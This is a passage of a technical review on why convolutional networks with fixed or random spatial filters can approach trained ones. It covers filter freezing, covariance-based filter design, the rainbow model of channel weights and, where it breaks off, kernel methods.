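A network with fixed wavelets and learned channel mixing can match ResNet-18 on ImageNet. Either wavelets suit photographs particularly well, or almost any varied set of filters would work once a network learns to combine channels. To find out which, researchers have fixed the spatial filters of ordinary convolutional networks in three ways: drawing them at random, designing them by formula, and copying them from a trained network. Copied filters were themselves learned, so experiments with them can show that filters are reusable but not that learning them is unnecessary.

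### Training only the channel mixing or only the spatial filters

In *Rethinking the Role of Spatial Mixing*, Cazenavette, Julin and Lucey (2025) split each ordinary convolution into two parts, which let them freeze one at its random starting values and train the other. The first part, a *depthwise convolution*, applies spatial filters to each channel separately. The second, a 1×1 convolution, mixes the results across channels.

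They did this in ResNets on CIFAR-10, CIFAR-100 and ImageNet, with nine 3×3 filters for each input channel. They also used ConvMixers, which have the split built in. A ConvMixer cuts the image into small patches and then repeats one type of block, which applies one large filter to each channel (8×8 here) and then a 1×1 convolution.

In both architectures, networks that learned only channel mixing came close to fully trained ones on ImageNet and CIFAR. Networks that learned only spatial filters did far worse. When Cazenavette and colleagues widened the ResNets by adding channels, the channel-only networks caught up with the fully trained ones.

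They plot the ImageNet accuracies without listing the values. *Understanding the Covariance Structure of Convolutional Filters* (Trockman, Willmott and Kolter, 2022) gives numbers for a similar ConvMixer, which also has 512 channels and 7×7 patches. After 50 passes through ImageNet, it reached 72.1% top-1 accuracy with trained filters and 67.3% with frozen random ones. This 4.8-point gap is much smaller than the 43-point gap between fixed scattering and ResNet-18.

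The comparison between the two parts is uneven, because channel mixing has more weights. With $d$ filters of size $k\times k$ for each of $C_{\text{in}}$ input channels, and $C_{\text{out}}$ output channels, a layer has

$$C_{\text{in}}\,d\,k^2\ \text{spatial weights}\quad\text{and}\quad C_{\text{in}}\,d\,C_{\text{out}}\ \text{mixing weights}.$$

The ratio of mixing weights to spatial weights is $C_{\text{out}}/k^2$.

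| Layer | Spatial weights | Mixing weights | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet, 64 channels, nine 3×3 filters each | 5,184 | 36,864 | 7 |
| ResNet, 512 channels, nine 3×3 filters each | 41,472 | 2,359,296 | 57 |
| ConvMixer for CIFAR, 128 channels, one 8×8 filter each | 8,192 | 16,384 | 2 |
| ConvMixer for ImageNet, 512 channels, one 8×8 filter each | 32,768 | 262,144 | 8 |

Cazenavette and colleagues correctly reply that ordinary convolutions have the same imbalance. The experiment therefore shows which part of a typical network does more of the learning, but it doesn't show that a single mixing weight contributes more than a single spatial weight. The CIFAR ConvMixer is the fairest test in this respect because its channel-only networks had only twice as many trained weights per block, and they were still far ahead.

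### Which fixed filters fail

Not every fixed filter works. Cazenavette and colleagues compared four kinds in networks that learned only channel mixing:

| Fixed filters | Result |
|---|---|
| Different random filters for every channel | slightly below full training |
| The same nine random filters for every channel | large drop |
| Box filters, which average a neighbourhood | further drop |
| Identity filters, which copy each pixel | failure |

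Like a BagNet with one-pixel patches, a network with identity filters never compares neighbouring positions. Box filters combine neighbouring positions but respond equally to horizontal and vertical edges.

Cazenavette and colleagues explain the success of random filters by their *spectral coverage*, the range of spatial frequencies to which at least one filter in the set responds. They compute the Fourier transform of every filter and take the largest magnitude at each frequency. A few random filters leave gaps in coverage, but the gaps fill quickly as more filters are added. The learned channel mixing can then select whichever frequencies are useful.

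Two of their own results count against this hypothesis. A single identity filter has complete coverage by this measure because it passes all frequencies equally, yet identity filters fail. Smoothing the random filters of a ConvMixer removed their high frequencies but did not reduce accuracy on ordinary images. Having filters that differ from one another seems to matter more than covering every frequency.

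### How channel mixing can build new spatial filters

The need for different filters has a simple algebraic explanation. In *The Power of Linear Combinations* (2023), Gavrikov and Keuper point out that mixing the outputs of several filters is the same as applying one new filter:

$$\sum_m P_m\,(f_m\star x)=\Big(\sum_m P_m f_m\Big)\star x.$$

Here the $f_m$ are the frozen filters and the $P_m$ are learned mixing weights. For example, two arbitrary frozen filters on a pair of neighbouring pixels might be (2, 1) and (1, 3). Adding −0.8 times the first output to 0.6 times the second gives exactly the output of the edge filter (−1, +1), without changing either filter.

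A 3×3 filter has nine weights, and nine random filters are almost certainly linearly independent, so any 3×3 filter can be written as a weighted sum of them. If there is no non-linear step between the filters and the channel mixing, a ResNet with nine random filters per channel can therefore represent any ordinary 3×3 convolution, and "channel-only" training also learns spatial filters indirectly. Training only the spatial filters lacks this advantage, because a few spatial weights cannot compensate for random mixing between hundreds of channels.

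The same reasoning applies if every channel uses the same nine filters, so missing filters can't explain the drop in that control. Difficulty in training is a more likely cause. Some combinations of nine random filters require large, finely balanced weights, and with a shared set, the same combinations are equally hard to reach in every channel.

Gavrikov and Keuper's results on ImageNet fit this explanation. They froze the spatial filters of seven standard networks at random values. ResNet-18, which has no 1×1 convolutions after its spatial filters, lost 35.3 points of top-1 accuracy. The other six, which do have them, lost between 3.2 and 8.2 points.

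They then added a 1×1 convolution after every spatial convolution in a variant of ResNet-18, with no nonlinearity between the two. The expansion factor $E$ is the number of frozen filters per output channel.

| Network | Frozen random filters, top-1 (%) | Trained filters, top-1 (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Without added mixing | 37.9 | 72.6 |
| $E=1$ | 61.3 | 71.8 |
| $E=8$ | 71.3 | 71.9 |
| $E=64$ | 72.5 | 71.9 |

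In this design each frozen filter covers all the input channels, so in a layer with $C$ input and $C$ output channels it has $9C$ weights. $EC$ random filters therefore span a fraction $E/9$ of the dimensions of the filter space, which is 11% for $E=1$, 89% for $E=8$, and 100% from $E=9$ upward. Accuracy rises steeply up to $E=8$ and very little afterwards, as expected if the mixing weights combine the random filters into the ones needed for the task.

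So the random network that matches an ordinary ResNet still uses learned spatial filters. It also learns them inefficiently, since at $E=64$ its mixing layers have about seven times as many trained weights as the convolutions they replace.

A network can't build filters exactly by mixing frozen ones if there is a non-linearity between the filtering and the mixing. Gavrikov and Keuper tested the effect on accuracy using CIFAR-10 with $E=64$. With nothing between the two steps, frozen filters did slightly better than trained ones, at 91.7% against 91.2%. With normalisation and a ReLU between them, trained filters did better, at 94.7% against 93.3%.

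### Designing filters for networks with one filter per channel

Many newer networks have just one spatial filter per channel. In ConvMixers, a non-linearity follows that filter, so random filters can't be linearly combined into better ones. Newer networks also tend to use larger filters, and Gavrikov and Keuper found that freezing random filters on CIFAR-10 reduced accuracy more as filter size increased from 3×3 to 9×9. Trained 9×9 filters vary mostly near the centre, while random ones vary equally everywhere. Combinations of random filters came to resemble the trained ones but were never as sharp.

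Trockman and colleagues described this structure with a *covariance matrix*, which records how strongly each pair of weights varies together across the filters of a layer. For 9×9 filters it has 81×81 entries. In trained ConvMixers and ConvNeXts (another recent type of convolutional network), neighbouring weights were correlated, and the variance was usually highest at the centre and spread outward in deeper layers. They approximated this with a formula. For two positions $p$ and $q$, measured from the centre of the filter, the covariance is

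$$\Sigma(p,q)=\tfrac12\Big[\big(z(p)+z(q)\big)\,z(p-q)-z(p)\,z(q)\Big],\qquad z(p)=e^{-|p|^2/2\sigma}.$$

The first term makes nearby weights similar, and the factors $z(p)$ and $z(q)$ make weights far from the centre small. The second term gives some distant pairs of weights opposite signs. The parameter $\sigma$ increases with depth. In one ImageNet setting, it rises from 0.15 in the first layer to 0.775 in the last, so the variance of a weight next to the centre grows from 7% to 77% of the central weight's variance.

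They then drew filters from a normal distribution with this covariance. Each filter is random, but smooth and centred. All networks in the table trained for 50 passes through ImageNet, and "designed" is the better of two settings of the formula.

| Network | Trained, random start (%) | Trained, designed start (%) | Frozen random (%) | Frozen designed (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ConvMixer, 512 channels, 12 layers | 72.1 | 72.3 | 67.3 | 68.9 |
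| ConvMixer, 1,024 channels, 24 layers | 74.2 | 75.5 | 69.7 | 74.3 |
| ConvMixer, 1,024 channels, 32 layers | 72.2 | 75.0 | 64.9 | 73.1 |
| ConvNeXt-Atto | 70.0 | 68.1 | 51.4 | 64.5 |
| ConvNeXt-Tiny | 76.0 | 77.1 | 64.2 | 75.2 |

Networks with frozen random filters score between 4.5 and 18.5 points lower than the same networks with filters trained from a random start. So not just any varied set of filters will do, at least for networks of this kind. Designed filters recover most of the loss in four of the five networks. In the two larger ConvMixers, frozen designed filters outperform filters trained from a random start.

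That result partly reflects a poor baseline. In the deepest ConvMixer, starting from the designed filters and then training them gave 75.0%, 1.9 points more than leaving them frozen. Frozen designed filters are 1.2 to 5.4 points behind the best trained version of each network. The short training also favours a good starting point. After 150 passes, starting from the designed filters improved a fully trained ConvNeXt-Tiny by only 0.1 points.

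The formula still depends slightly on learning. Trockman and colleagues based its form on trained filters and chose its three constants by comparing accuracies in short ImageNet runs. However, three constants are negligible compared with the thousands of filter weights they replace.

Learning only some of the filters may be enough to close the remaining gap. *Parameter-Efficient 3D Segmentation of Liver and Liver tumors* (2026) reports a test on a two-dimensional benchmark of five versions of a network that outlines organs in medical scans, with between 29% and 84% of the depthwise filters frozen. All five did better than a fully frozen network, and they did not differ significantly from one another. The task is very different from ImageNet, where nobody has reported such a test with these networks.

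### Copying filters from a trained network

Trockman and colleagues also compared random, designed and copied filters directly, in a ConvMixer trained for ten passes through ImageNet.

| Spatial filters | Top-1 (%) |
|---|---|
| Frozen, random | 47.4 |
| Frozen, drawn from the designed covariance | 52.2 |
| Frozen, drawn from the covariance of a trained network | 53.4 |
| Frozen, copied from a trained network | 54.4 |
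| Trained from a random start | 54.5 |

Copying the filters recovers nearly all of the accuracy that random filters lose, and designing them recovers about two thirds. Using the covariance of a trained network's filters recovers 6.0 of the 7.1 points, so most of the benefit of copying comes from general properties such as smoothness, and little from the exact shape of individual filters. Covariances from a network with 64 channels instead of 512 worked almost as well, at 52.7%.

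In *The Master Key Filters Hypothesis*, Babaiee, Kiasari and colleagues (2025) propose that depthwise filters converge to the same general set regardless of the images, task or architecture. To test this, they divided ImageNet into man-made and natural classes. They trained a ConvNeXt-Tiny on the man-made classes, copied its spatial filters into a new network, froze them, and trained the new network's remaining weights on the natural classes.

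The network with copied filters reached 86.9% accuracy, the same as one that learned its own. When Babaiee and colleagues shuffled the copied filters across layers, accuracy fell only to 86.2%. When they repeated the filters of the first three layers throughout the network, accuracy was again 86.9%. Deep layers evidently don't need spatial filters specific to their depth or to particular object classes.

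Ordinary convolutions transfer less well, especially in small networks. A ResNet-50 kept 92.5% of its accuracy on the natural classes after the same procedure, while ResNet-18 and ResNet-34 kept considerably less. Copying an ordinary convolution also copies its channel mixing, which may be the part specific to the original classes.

Babaiee and colleagues tested this by training a small ConvNeXt on Food-101, a set of food photographs, then copying either its spatial filters or its channel mixing into a new network and freezing the copied part. The original network reached 87.6% accuracy. The new network reached 87.3% with the copied spatial filters, but only 63.6% with the copied channel mixing.

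This is weaker evidence than it looks that channel mixing is the specialised part, because the copied weights came from the same task. They had already achieved 87.6% with the original spatial filters, so a good solution existed and training did not reach it. Babaiee and colleagues also suspect a training problem. The same problem could have lowered the accuracy of the spatial-only networks that Cazenavette and colleagues trained.

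Filters can be general because photographs of all kinds have similar statistics. *A Theory of Contrastive Learning with Natural Images* (2026) describes networks trained without class labels to give similar outputs for shifted copies of an image. On ImageNet, almost all of the 256 learned filters were simple sine waves plus noise. The network also learned sine waves from photographs of faces, whose statistics vary strongly with position. The shape of the filters depended on how the images were altered. When the copies were mirrored instead of shifted, some filters combined two waves.

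### Eight filters for a whole network

If trained filters are so alike, a network might need only a few different ones. In *The Quest for Universal Master Key Filters in DS-CNNs* (2025), Babaiee and colleagues compressed the 7×7 filters of trained networks into a one-dimensional code and sampled 50 representative filters from it. They replaced every filter in a ConvNeXt V2 Tiny with the closest of these 50, after rescaling it and adding a constant. They then removed the least useful candidates one at a time, added variants of the best ten, and repeated the search. Accuracy dropped sharply once fewer than about eight filters remained.

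Of the eight filters, four subtract neighbouring pixels, two are smoothed horizontal and vertical derivatives, one subtracts the surroundings from the centre, and one is a slight blur. Replacing all 6,624 filters of the network with these eight, without retraining, lowered its accuracy from 83.0% to 76.7%. Using eight random filters instead lowered it to 0.1%, the level of guessing. This result is weak evidence about random filters in general, because the other weights were not retrained to work with them.

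In *Modelling and analysis of the 8 filters*, Lindeberg, Babaiee and Kiasari (2025) replaced the eight extracted filters with formulas. Each formula smooths with a discrete version of a Gaussian, and all but the blur then take differences between pixels or sharpen the result. They froze the filters and trained the rest of the network on ImageNet, with three runs per version.

| Spatial filters in ConvNeXt V2 Tiny | Top-1 (%) |
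|---|---|
| All 6,624 trained | 82.79 |
| Eight extracted from a trained network, frozen | 82.70 |
| Eight given by formulas, frozen | 82.54 |
| Eight given by formulas, amount of smoothing trained | 82.61 |

The formulas cost a quarter of a point, in a network 13 points more accurate than ResNet-18. They are also simpler than the wavelets of the scattering transform, with derivatives in only two directions instead of eight. Channel mixing can supply the others, because the derivative in any direction $\varphi$ is a weighted sum of two:

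$$\partial_\varphi=\cos\varphi\;\partial_x+\sin\varphi\;\partial_y.$$

In a ConvNeXt, the two derivatives act on different channels, so this holds exactly only if both channels contain the same signal. Lindeberg and colleagues therefore apply the argument to the filters as a group, not individually.

The experiment still depends on learned filters in two ways. Lindeberg and colleagues chose each channel's filter by finding which of the eight best matched the filter a fully trained network had learned for that channel. About 63% of the channels received the blur. They also started the remaining weights from a network with trainable spatial filters that had already learned to fill in hidden parts of images, so the channel mixing had developed alongside learned filters before the fixed ones replaced them. A test that didn't depend on learned filters would assign the eight filters to channels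 by a rule or at random, and start all other weights from random values.

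## What the learned channel weights contain

A network with fixed wavelets can match ResNet-18 if it learns how to mix channels, so the mixing matrices must hold much of what a fixed representation lacks. These matrices are hard to study, partly because two networks trained on the same images from different random starting values end up with matrices that look unrelated, even when the networks are equally accurate.

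Guth, Ménard and colleagues (2023) proposed a way around this in *A Rainbow in Deep Network Black Boxes*. Their *rainbow model* treats each layer's weights as random draws from a probability distribution, and training as a search for the right distribution. The simplest version describes wide networks trained on CIFAR-10 fairly well but fails on ImageNet.

### Comparing networks after a rotation

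Each row of a mixing matrix contains the weights of one output channel, or *neuron*. Suppose the first layer of one network has two channels, which contain an edge value $e$ and a texture value $t$. In a second network, the first-layer channels contain $(e+t)/\sqrt2$ and $(e-t)/\sqrt2$. The two layers hold the same information in different coordinates, so a neuron in the next layer that responds only to edges needs the weights (1, 0) in the first network and (0.71, 0.71) in the second.

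To remove this difference, Guth and colleagues look for the rotation $A$ that best maps the channel values $\hat\phi(x)$ of one network onto the values $\phi(x)$ of another:

$$\min_{A^TA=\mathrm{Id}}\ \mathbb E_x\big\|A\,\hat\phi(x)-\phi(x)\big\|^2.$$

The minimum has an exact formula, and "rotation" here includes reflections. In the example, the edge neuron has weights (1, 0) in both networks after alignment.

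A theorem explains why a rotation should be enough to align two wide layers. A layer's measured similarity between two images is an average over its neurons. If the neurons are independent draws from one distribution, this average approaches a fixed value as the number of neurons $n$ grows, with a mean squared error of order $1/n$. Two layers that give the same similarity for every pair of images can differ only by a rotation.

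The guaranteed error after alignment shrinks more slowly, like $n^{-\eta}$ with

$$\eta=\frac{\alpha-1}{2(2\alpha-1)},$$

where the variance of the channel values along their $m$-th principal direction falls like $m^{-\alpha}$. With $\alpha=2$, $\eta$ is 1/6, so halving the guaranteed error takes 64 times as many neurons. In trained networks $\alpha$ was close to 1, where the theorem guarantees almost nothing. The aligned values converged anyway. As Guth and colleagues widened their networks, the differences shrank in every layer of a scattering network on CIFAR-10, and in most layers of a ResNet-18 on ImageNet. In the last few layers of the ResNet, the error was still about as large as the values themselves at the greatest width they tried.

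### Random neurons with a learned covariance

In the rainbow model, each neuron's weights are an independent draw from the layer's distribution, rotated into the coordinates of the layer below. The Gaussian version assumes a normal distribution with mean zero, so a covariance matrix $C_j$ describes layer $j$ completely:

$$W_j=G_j\,\hat C_j^{1/2},\qquad \hat C_j=\hat A_{j-1}^{T}\,C_j\,\hat A_{j-1}.$$

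Here $\hat A_{j-1}$ is the alignment rotation of the layer below, and $G_j$ is a matrix of independent standard normal numbers. $G_j$ contains no information about images, so everything the layer learned is in $C_j$.

For example, such a layer with three input channels might have a diagonal covariance with entries 4, 1 and 0, whose square root is diagonal with entries 2, 1 and 0. If the random draw gives three neurons the rows (1, 0.5, −0.8), (−0.5, 1, 0.3) and (0.5, −1.5, 1.2), multiplying by the square root turns them into the weights (2, 0.5, 0), (−1, 1, 0) and (1, −1.5, 0).

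| Input | After $C^{1/2}$ | Neurons after the ReLU |
|---|---|---|
| (1, 2, 5) | (2, 2, 0) | 3, 1, 0 |
| (1, 2, −5) | (2, 2, 0) | 3, 1, 0 |
| (2, 1, 5) | (4, 1, 0) | 4.5, 0, 0.5 |

The covariance first reduces three dimensions to two by discarding the third channel, which makes the first two inputs identical. It also doubles the weight of the first channel. The random neurons then expand the two remaining numbers into one non-linear feature per neuron. Another random draw would give different neurons, but they would depend on the same two numbers.

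At every layer, a deep rainbow network learns which directions to keep and how strongly to weight them, but its weights are otherwise random.

### Redrawing the weights of networks trained on CIFAR-10

If the covariances contain what a network has learned, replacing its weights with new ones drawn from the same covariances should lose little accuracy. Guth and colleagues tested this on scattering networks with seven hidden layers of learned channel mixing. They estimated the covariances from one trained network and drew a new first layer. They then ran the training images through it, aligned its output with the original layer's output, rotated the next layer's covariance to match, and drew that layer.

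| Network at the greatest width tested | CIFAR-10 accuracy (%) |
|---|---|
| Trained | 92 |
| Redrawn, with a newly trained classifier | 89 |
| Redrawn, with the original classifier rotated to fit | 85 |

The redrawn network shares no individual neuron with the original but loses only 3 points with a new classifier. The loss is larger in narrower networks.

This doesn't prove that the learned covariances are necessary for 89% accuracy. Guth and colleagues note that most fixed methods of this type stay below 83% on CIFAR-10, but they also cite one that reaches 90% with a kernel derived from an infinitely wide network with random weights. Redrawing the same scattering network with identity covariances would be a stricter control and would show how much the learned ones contribute.

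Multiplying the trained weights by the inverse of $\hat C_j^{1/2}$ tests the factorisation directly, because the result should be a matrix of independent random numbers, whose eigenvalues fall within a known range. Across 50 networks, 2% of the eigenvalues fell outside this range in layer 2, 4% in layer 4 and 8% in layer 6. Before the multiplication, the share in layer 6 was over 25%. The covariance therefore accounts for most of the structure in the weights, but for less of it in the deeper layers.

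How the weights change during training suggests why the Gaussian version fits. Guth and colleagues tracked each neuron's weights along the principal directions of the final covariance. Training stretched the whole population along the leading directions, one after another, but hardly changed the neurons' positions relative to each other. The final weights were approximately the random initial weights multiplied by $\hat C_j^{1/2}$, so undoing the stretch would nearly recover the initial weights.

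### How many directions matter

The covariances have few large eigenvalues. In a smaller scattering network with three hidden layers, which reached 84% on CIFAR-10, the leading eigenvalues decayed exponentially and the rest appeared to be left over from the random initialization. When Guth and colleagues projected the weights of a network of width 128 onto the leading directions, about 30 were enough to keep its accuracy.

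Networks trained on digits have a similar structure. *HalfNet* (2026) reports that in a small network trained on MNIST, nine directions hold 60% of the squared weight in the first layer, which has 784 inputs and 64 neurons, and 17 hold 80%. The paper builds on this idea with a network, also called HalfNet, that learns a covariance during training and samples its neurons from it. A small number of directions recovers much of the predictive performance.

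Finding these directions may not require labels. Guth and colleagues projected a layer's trained weights onto the first few principal directions of the layer's input, which depend only on the images passing through it. On CIFAR-10, this worked almost as well as using the principal directions of the weights themselves, and much better than using random directions. The match was closest in the early layers.

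This test still relied on labels, because the inputs to each layer came from earlier layers trained with labels, and the weights within the chosen subspace were the trained ones. The result shows that unlabelled activations indicate where in the input space a layer's weights lie, but not that a network could learn the weights themselves without labels.

### Where the Gaussian version fails

Guth and colleagues repeated the analysis on scattering networks trained on ImageNet and found the Gaussian version "inadequate at widths used in practice". They do not report the accuracy of redrawn ImageNet networks, so the size of the failure is unknown.

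The low-rank structure also appears on ImageNet, where each layer reduces its input to a small subspace. In both a ten-layer scattering network and a ResNet-18, each with 89% top-5 accuracy, the leading eigenvalues again fell off exponentially. The typical number of important directions rose from about 10 in the early layers to about 60 in the late ones. However, the assumption that neurons point in random directions within each layer's subspace does not hold on ImageNet.

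The rainbow model is the best available account of what channel mixing learns, but its tested form fails on ImageNet, which limits how much it can explain about the gap. The model works on CIFAR-10, where the trained scattering network is only 2 points more accurate than the best fixed kernel that Guth and colleagues cite. On ImageNet, a learned network is 43 points more accurate than fixed scattering with the same type of classifier.

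The ImageNet network may have been too narrow for the Gaussian version to apply. It had between 32 and 512 channels per layer, no more than the standard CIFAR-10 version, although it had to separate 100 times as many classes. Guth and colleagues suggest that the Gaussian version may need wider networks for harder tasks. Testing this would require training much wider networks on ImageNet. Other recent work on weight statistics has also used small images. *Mimetic Initialization of MLPs* (2026), for example, estimates covariances from about 10,000 networks trained on CIFAR-10, each with at most about 10,000 weights.

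### Specialised neurons

The other possible reason is that neurons in ImageNet networks specialise. Guth and colleagues refer to many observations of individual neurons in these networks responding to a recognisable kind of content.

The covariance of neurons' weights can't show whether the neurons specialise. Suppose one input direction measures fur and another measures grass. Half the neurons respond only to fur, with weights (1, 0) or (−1, 0) equally often, and the other half respond only to grass, with weights (0, 1) or (0, −1) equally often. Both weights then have mean zero and variance ½, and they are uncorrelated. A normal distribution with the same mean and covariance produces weight vectors in every direction, so almost every neuron drawn from it responds to both fur and grass.

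Later layers can separate the two again by combining enough neurons, which is why width helps. But the number of neurons needed grows quickly with the number of directions. In two dimensions, 22% of random neurons lie within 10° of one of the two axes. With 60 equally weighted directions, the chance that a random neuron lies within even 45° of a particular axis is less than one in a billion.

Guth and colleagues propose replacing the single normal distribution with a Gaussian mixture that has one component for each group of specialised neurons. They did not test this on ImageNet.

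Specialisation is not confined to ImageNet. Brown, Vyas and Bansal (2023), in *On Privileged and Convergent Bases in Neural Network Representations*, took an ordinary convolutional network with 92% accuracy on CIFAR-10 and rotated the outputs of its first layer at random, before the non-linearity. They froze this layer and retrained the others, then did the same with the second layer, and so on. A rotation $O$ leaves the covariance of the weights exactly as it was, because

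$$(OW)^T(OW)=W^TO^TOW=W^TW.$$

Accuracy fell about as much as if the frozen layers had kept their random starting weights, and the drop grew with depth. This suggests that the covariance is not all that matters, since the later layers should otherwise have been able to adapt.

The scattering networks reached the same accuracy on the same images, so the dataset alone can't explain why they tolerate redrawing. One likely reason is that their wavelets are fixed. An ordinary network's neurons also contain spatial filters, each tuned to a particular frequency and orientation, and rotating the channels mixes these filters. Guth and colleagues note that a single normal distribution can't produce such filters. The redrawn scattering networks also had a skip connection, which may help the next layer undo a rotation, and they were wide, but Brown and colleagues did not test whether a wider network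 would tolerate rotation better.

A neuron can matter in one network even if other networks have no equivalent. Brown and colleagues paired up the neurons of separately trained ResNet-20s as well as possible, and the match did not improve even when they made the networks 32 times wider. For all but the narrowest networks, two trained networks matched less well than two untrained ones. *Soft Matching Distance* (2023) used a different baseline and found that the neurons of ResNet-20s trained on CIFAR-10 match significantly better than randomly rotated versions of them. *Convergent Learning* (2015) found that many neurons have a close counterpart in a separately trained network, while others have none.

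More recent work points to partial agreement of this kind. *Partially canonical axes in large language model representations* (de Varda, D'Elia and colleagues, 2026) cites a finding by Khosla and colleagues that the neurons of vision networks match across networks better than rotated ones do. In their own tests on language models, de Varda and colleagues found a very consistent but small difference. The average correlation between matched neurons fell from 0.27 to 0.25 after a random rotation.

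One cause of specialisation is the non-linearity, which acts on each neuron separately and so treats the neurons' axes differently from all other directions. *The Spotlight Resonance Method* (2025) reports that the activations of trained networks cluster around the axes of the activation function. Changing the function to act along other axes made the clusters form around those axes instead. *Contravariance Theory* (2026) argues that task difficulty also matters, because hard tasks constrain the smallest networks able to solve them so tightly that even their individual neurons must match. This fits the suggestion that the Gaussian version needs networks that are large for their task, but nobody has yet tested the theory by measuring specialisation in ImageNet networks of increasing width.

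### Similar weights across image sets

The covariances can also be used to compare networks trained on different images. Guth and Ménard (2024), in *On the universality of neural encodings in CNNs*, used a simplified VGG network with ten fixed spatial filters per channel and learned channel mixing. They trained it on subsets of CIFAR-10, CIFAR-100 and ImageNet, aligned the layers, and measured how closely the covariances agreed. On their scale, 0 is the agreement expected after a random rotation, and 1 is the agreement between a covariance and an estimate of it from newly drawn neurons.

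The covariances were similar across image sets in the early and middle layers but became less similar towards the classifier. Training sets with more classes or more varied images led to covariances with a larger number of important directions. Guth and Ménard conclude that one could in principle build the shared part into a network in advance and learn only the deeper layers. The wavelet network of Passi and colleagues supports this, since it lost little accuracy on miniImageNet when its first five layers were trained without labels and then frozen.

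All the images in this comparison, including those from ImageNet, were 32×32 pixels. Shrinking a photograph removes the fine detail that distinguishes two breeds of dog, so covariances learned from full-size photographs might differ more from those learned on CIFAR.

Guth and Ménard also trained networks on ImageNet images with random labels. Two networks with different random labels had similar covariances up to the fifth layer, but the similarity between networks with true and random labels was only about 0.2. The channel weights therefore depend on the labels as well as the images. The main patterns in the spatial filters, by contrast, were nearly the same with true and random labels.

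In *The Universal Weight Subspace Hypothesis*, Kaushik, Chaudhari and colleagues (2025) looked for directions that the weights of different full-size networks share. They used five ResNet-50s, each trained on a different image set, to compute one low-dimensional subspace per layer, then projected every network's weights onto these subspaces.

| Image set | Original accuracy (%) | After projection (%) |
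|---|---|---|
| ImageNet | 80.9 | 77.9 |
| EuroSAT (satellite images) | 99.0 | 98.8 |
| CIFAR-10 | 97.4 | 95.9 |
| CIFAR-100 | 83.8 | 81.5 |
| Oxford-IIIT Pets | 93.5 | 83.8 |

The ImageNet network lost 3 points, but it was one of the networks used to define the subspace. Some of the five networks were also fine-tuned from pretrained ones, which could make their weights similar for reasons unrelated to the images. In a stricter test with nine ResNet-50s trained from scratch, average accuracy on held-out tasks fell from 81.0% to 77.9%. Kaushik and colleagues consider their subspaces for convolutional networks poor approximations because they had so few networks.

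The experiment supports the low-rank part of the rainbow model on ImageNet, but it does not test whether the neurons are random, because projection preserves each neuron's position within the subspace.

Networks may also compute similar things even when their weights differ. In *Universal dimensions of visual representation*, Chen and Bonner (2025) compared the outputs of networks with different architectures, tasks and training data, and found that the networks represent photographs using a shared set of dimensions.

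### Which directions the weights amplify

Beaglehole, Radhakrishnan and colleagues (2023) offer a description of the covariances that does hold on ImageNet. In *Mechanism of feature learning in convolutional neural networks*, they propose that the covariance of a layer's filters is proportional to the *average gradient outer product*:

$$W^TW\ \propto\ \sum_{x}\sum_{p}\nabla_p f(x)\,\nabla_p f(x)^T.$$

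The sums run over training images $x$ and patches $p$ of the layer's input, and $\nabla_p f(x)$ is the direction in which changing the patch alters the network's output most. According to this formula, the filters amplify the directions to which the output is most sensitive. In AlexNet, the VGG networks and the ResNets trained on ImageNet, the correlation between the two sides of the formula was above 0.9 in most cases.

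Part of this agreement follows from the chain rule. A patch $p$ affects the output only through $Wp$, so its gradient is $W^T\delta$, where $\delta$ is the gradient with respect to the layer's outputs. The right side therefore equals $W^TMW$, where $M$ is the sum of all the $\delta\delta^T$. If $M$ were proportional to the identity, the two sides would match for any weights. But the correlations were higher after training than before, so training must contribute to the match. Beaglehole and colleagues also prove the relation for one step of gradient descent from zero weights, under some conditions on the rest of the network.

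The formula makes no assumption about how individual neurons are distributed, so specialised neurons don't contradict it. However, both sides of the formula come from the same trained network. It identifies the directions a layer amplifies after training, but it gives no way to calculate from the photographs and labels alone which directions ImageNet requires.

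## Fixed kernels against learned features

A classifier can do badly on a fixed representation that contains all the information it needs, because it must learn from the training images how much weight to give each feature. If there are very many features, this may take more images than anyone has. According to this statistical explanation of the gap, a trained network does better because it learns a few features suited to the task and needs far fewer examples to weight them. Most of the supporting theory concerns kernel methods, which use fixed representations and are easy to analyse.

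### Kernel methods

A *kernel* $k(x,x')$ scores the similarity of two images by the inner product of their representations, $k(x,x')=\phi(x)\cdot\phi(x')$. A *kernel method* predicts the label of a new image $x$ from its similarity to the $n$ training images:

$$f(x)=\sum_{i=1}^{n}\alpha_i\,k(x,x_i),\qquad \alpha=(K+\lambda I)^{-1}y.$$

Here $K$ is the $n\times n$ matrix of similarities between training images, $y$ lists their labels as numbers, and $\lambda$ is a penalty that keeps the coefficients small. With several classes, each class gets its own list of labels and coefficients.

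The advantage of a kernel is that one can often compute it without listing the features. Pasternak (2025) derives this in *K-Inverse-RFM* for features that are products of two inputs. With two inputs, the features are $\phi(x)=(x_1^2,\,x_2^2,\,\sqrt2\,x_1x_2)$. The points (1, 2) and (3, 1) have the features (1, 4, 2√2) and (9, 1, 3√2), whose inner product is 9 + 4 + 12 = 25. Squaring the inner product of the two points gives the same number, (3 + 2)² = 25. With 1,000 inputs there are 500,500 such features, but the shortcut takes only about 1,000 multiplications.

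A kernel can therefore use a very large or even infinite set of features. But training changes only the coefficients $\alpha_i$, so the kernel gives any two images the same similarity score before and after training.

### Random features and the neural tangent kernel

Some kernels come directly from neural networks. If a layer of neurons keeps its random starting weights and only the linear classifier on top learns, the outputs of the neurons are *random features*. As the layer gets wider, the similarity they give to two images settles at a fixed value. Shankar, Fang and colleagues (2020), in *Neural Kernels Without Tangents*, use the known formula for ReLU neurons with normally distributed weights:

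$$k(x,x')=\frac{\|x\|\,\|x'\|}{\pi}\big(\sin\vartheta+(\pi-\vartheta)\cos\vartheta\big),$$

where $\vartheta$ is the angle between the two inputs. For inputs of length one, the similarity is 1 at 0°, 0.61 at 60°, 0.32 at 90° and 0 at 180°. Applying the formula once per layer, and adding up similarities over neighbouring positions for each convolution, gives the kernel of an infinitely wide convolutional network in which only the last layer learns. Such a kernel is called a *random-feature kernel* below.

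The *neural tangent kernel* describes a very wide network in which every layer learns. Let $f(\theta,x)$ be the output of a network with weights $\theta$, and let $u$ list its outputs on the training images. Gradient descent on the squared error, in very small steps, changes these outputs according to

$$\frac{du}{dt}=-H(t)\,(u-y),\qquad H_{ij}(t)=\frac{\partial f(\theta,x_i)}{\partial\theta}\cdot\frac{\partial f(\theta,x_j)}{\partial\theta}.$$

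The entry $H_{ij}$ measures how strongly a correction for image $j$ also changes the output for image $i$. In an ordinary network $H$ changes during training. Arora, Du and colleagues (2019), in *On Exact Computation with an Infinitely Wide Neural Net*, prove that in a sufficiently wide fully connected ReLU network it stays almost constant. The trained network then makes nearly the same predictions as a kernel method with

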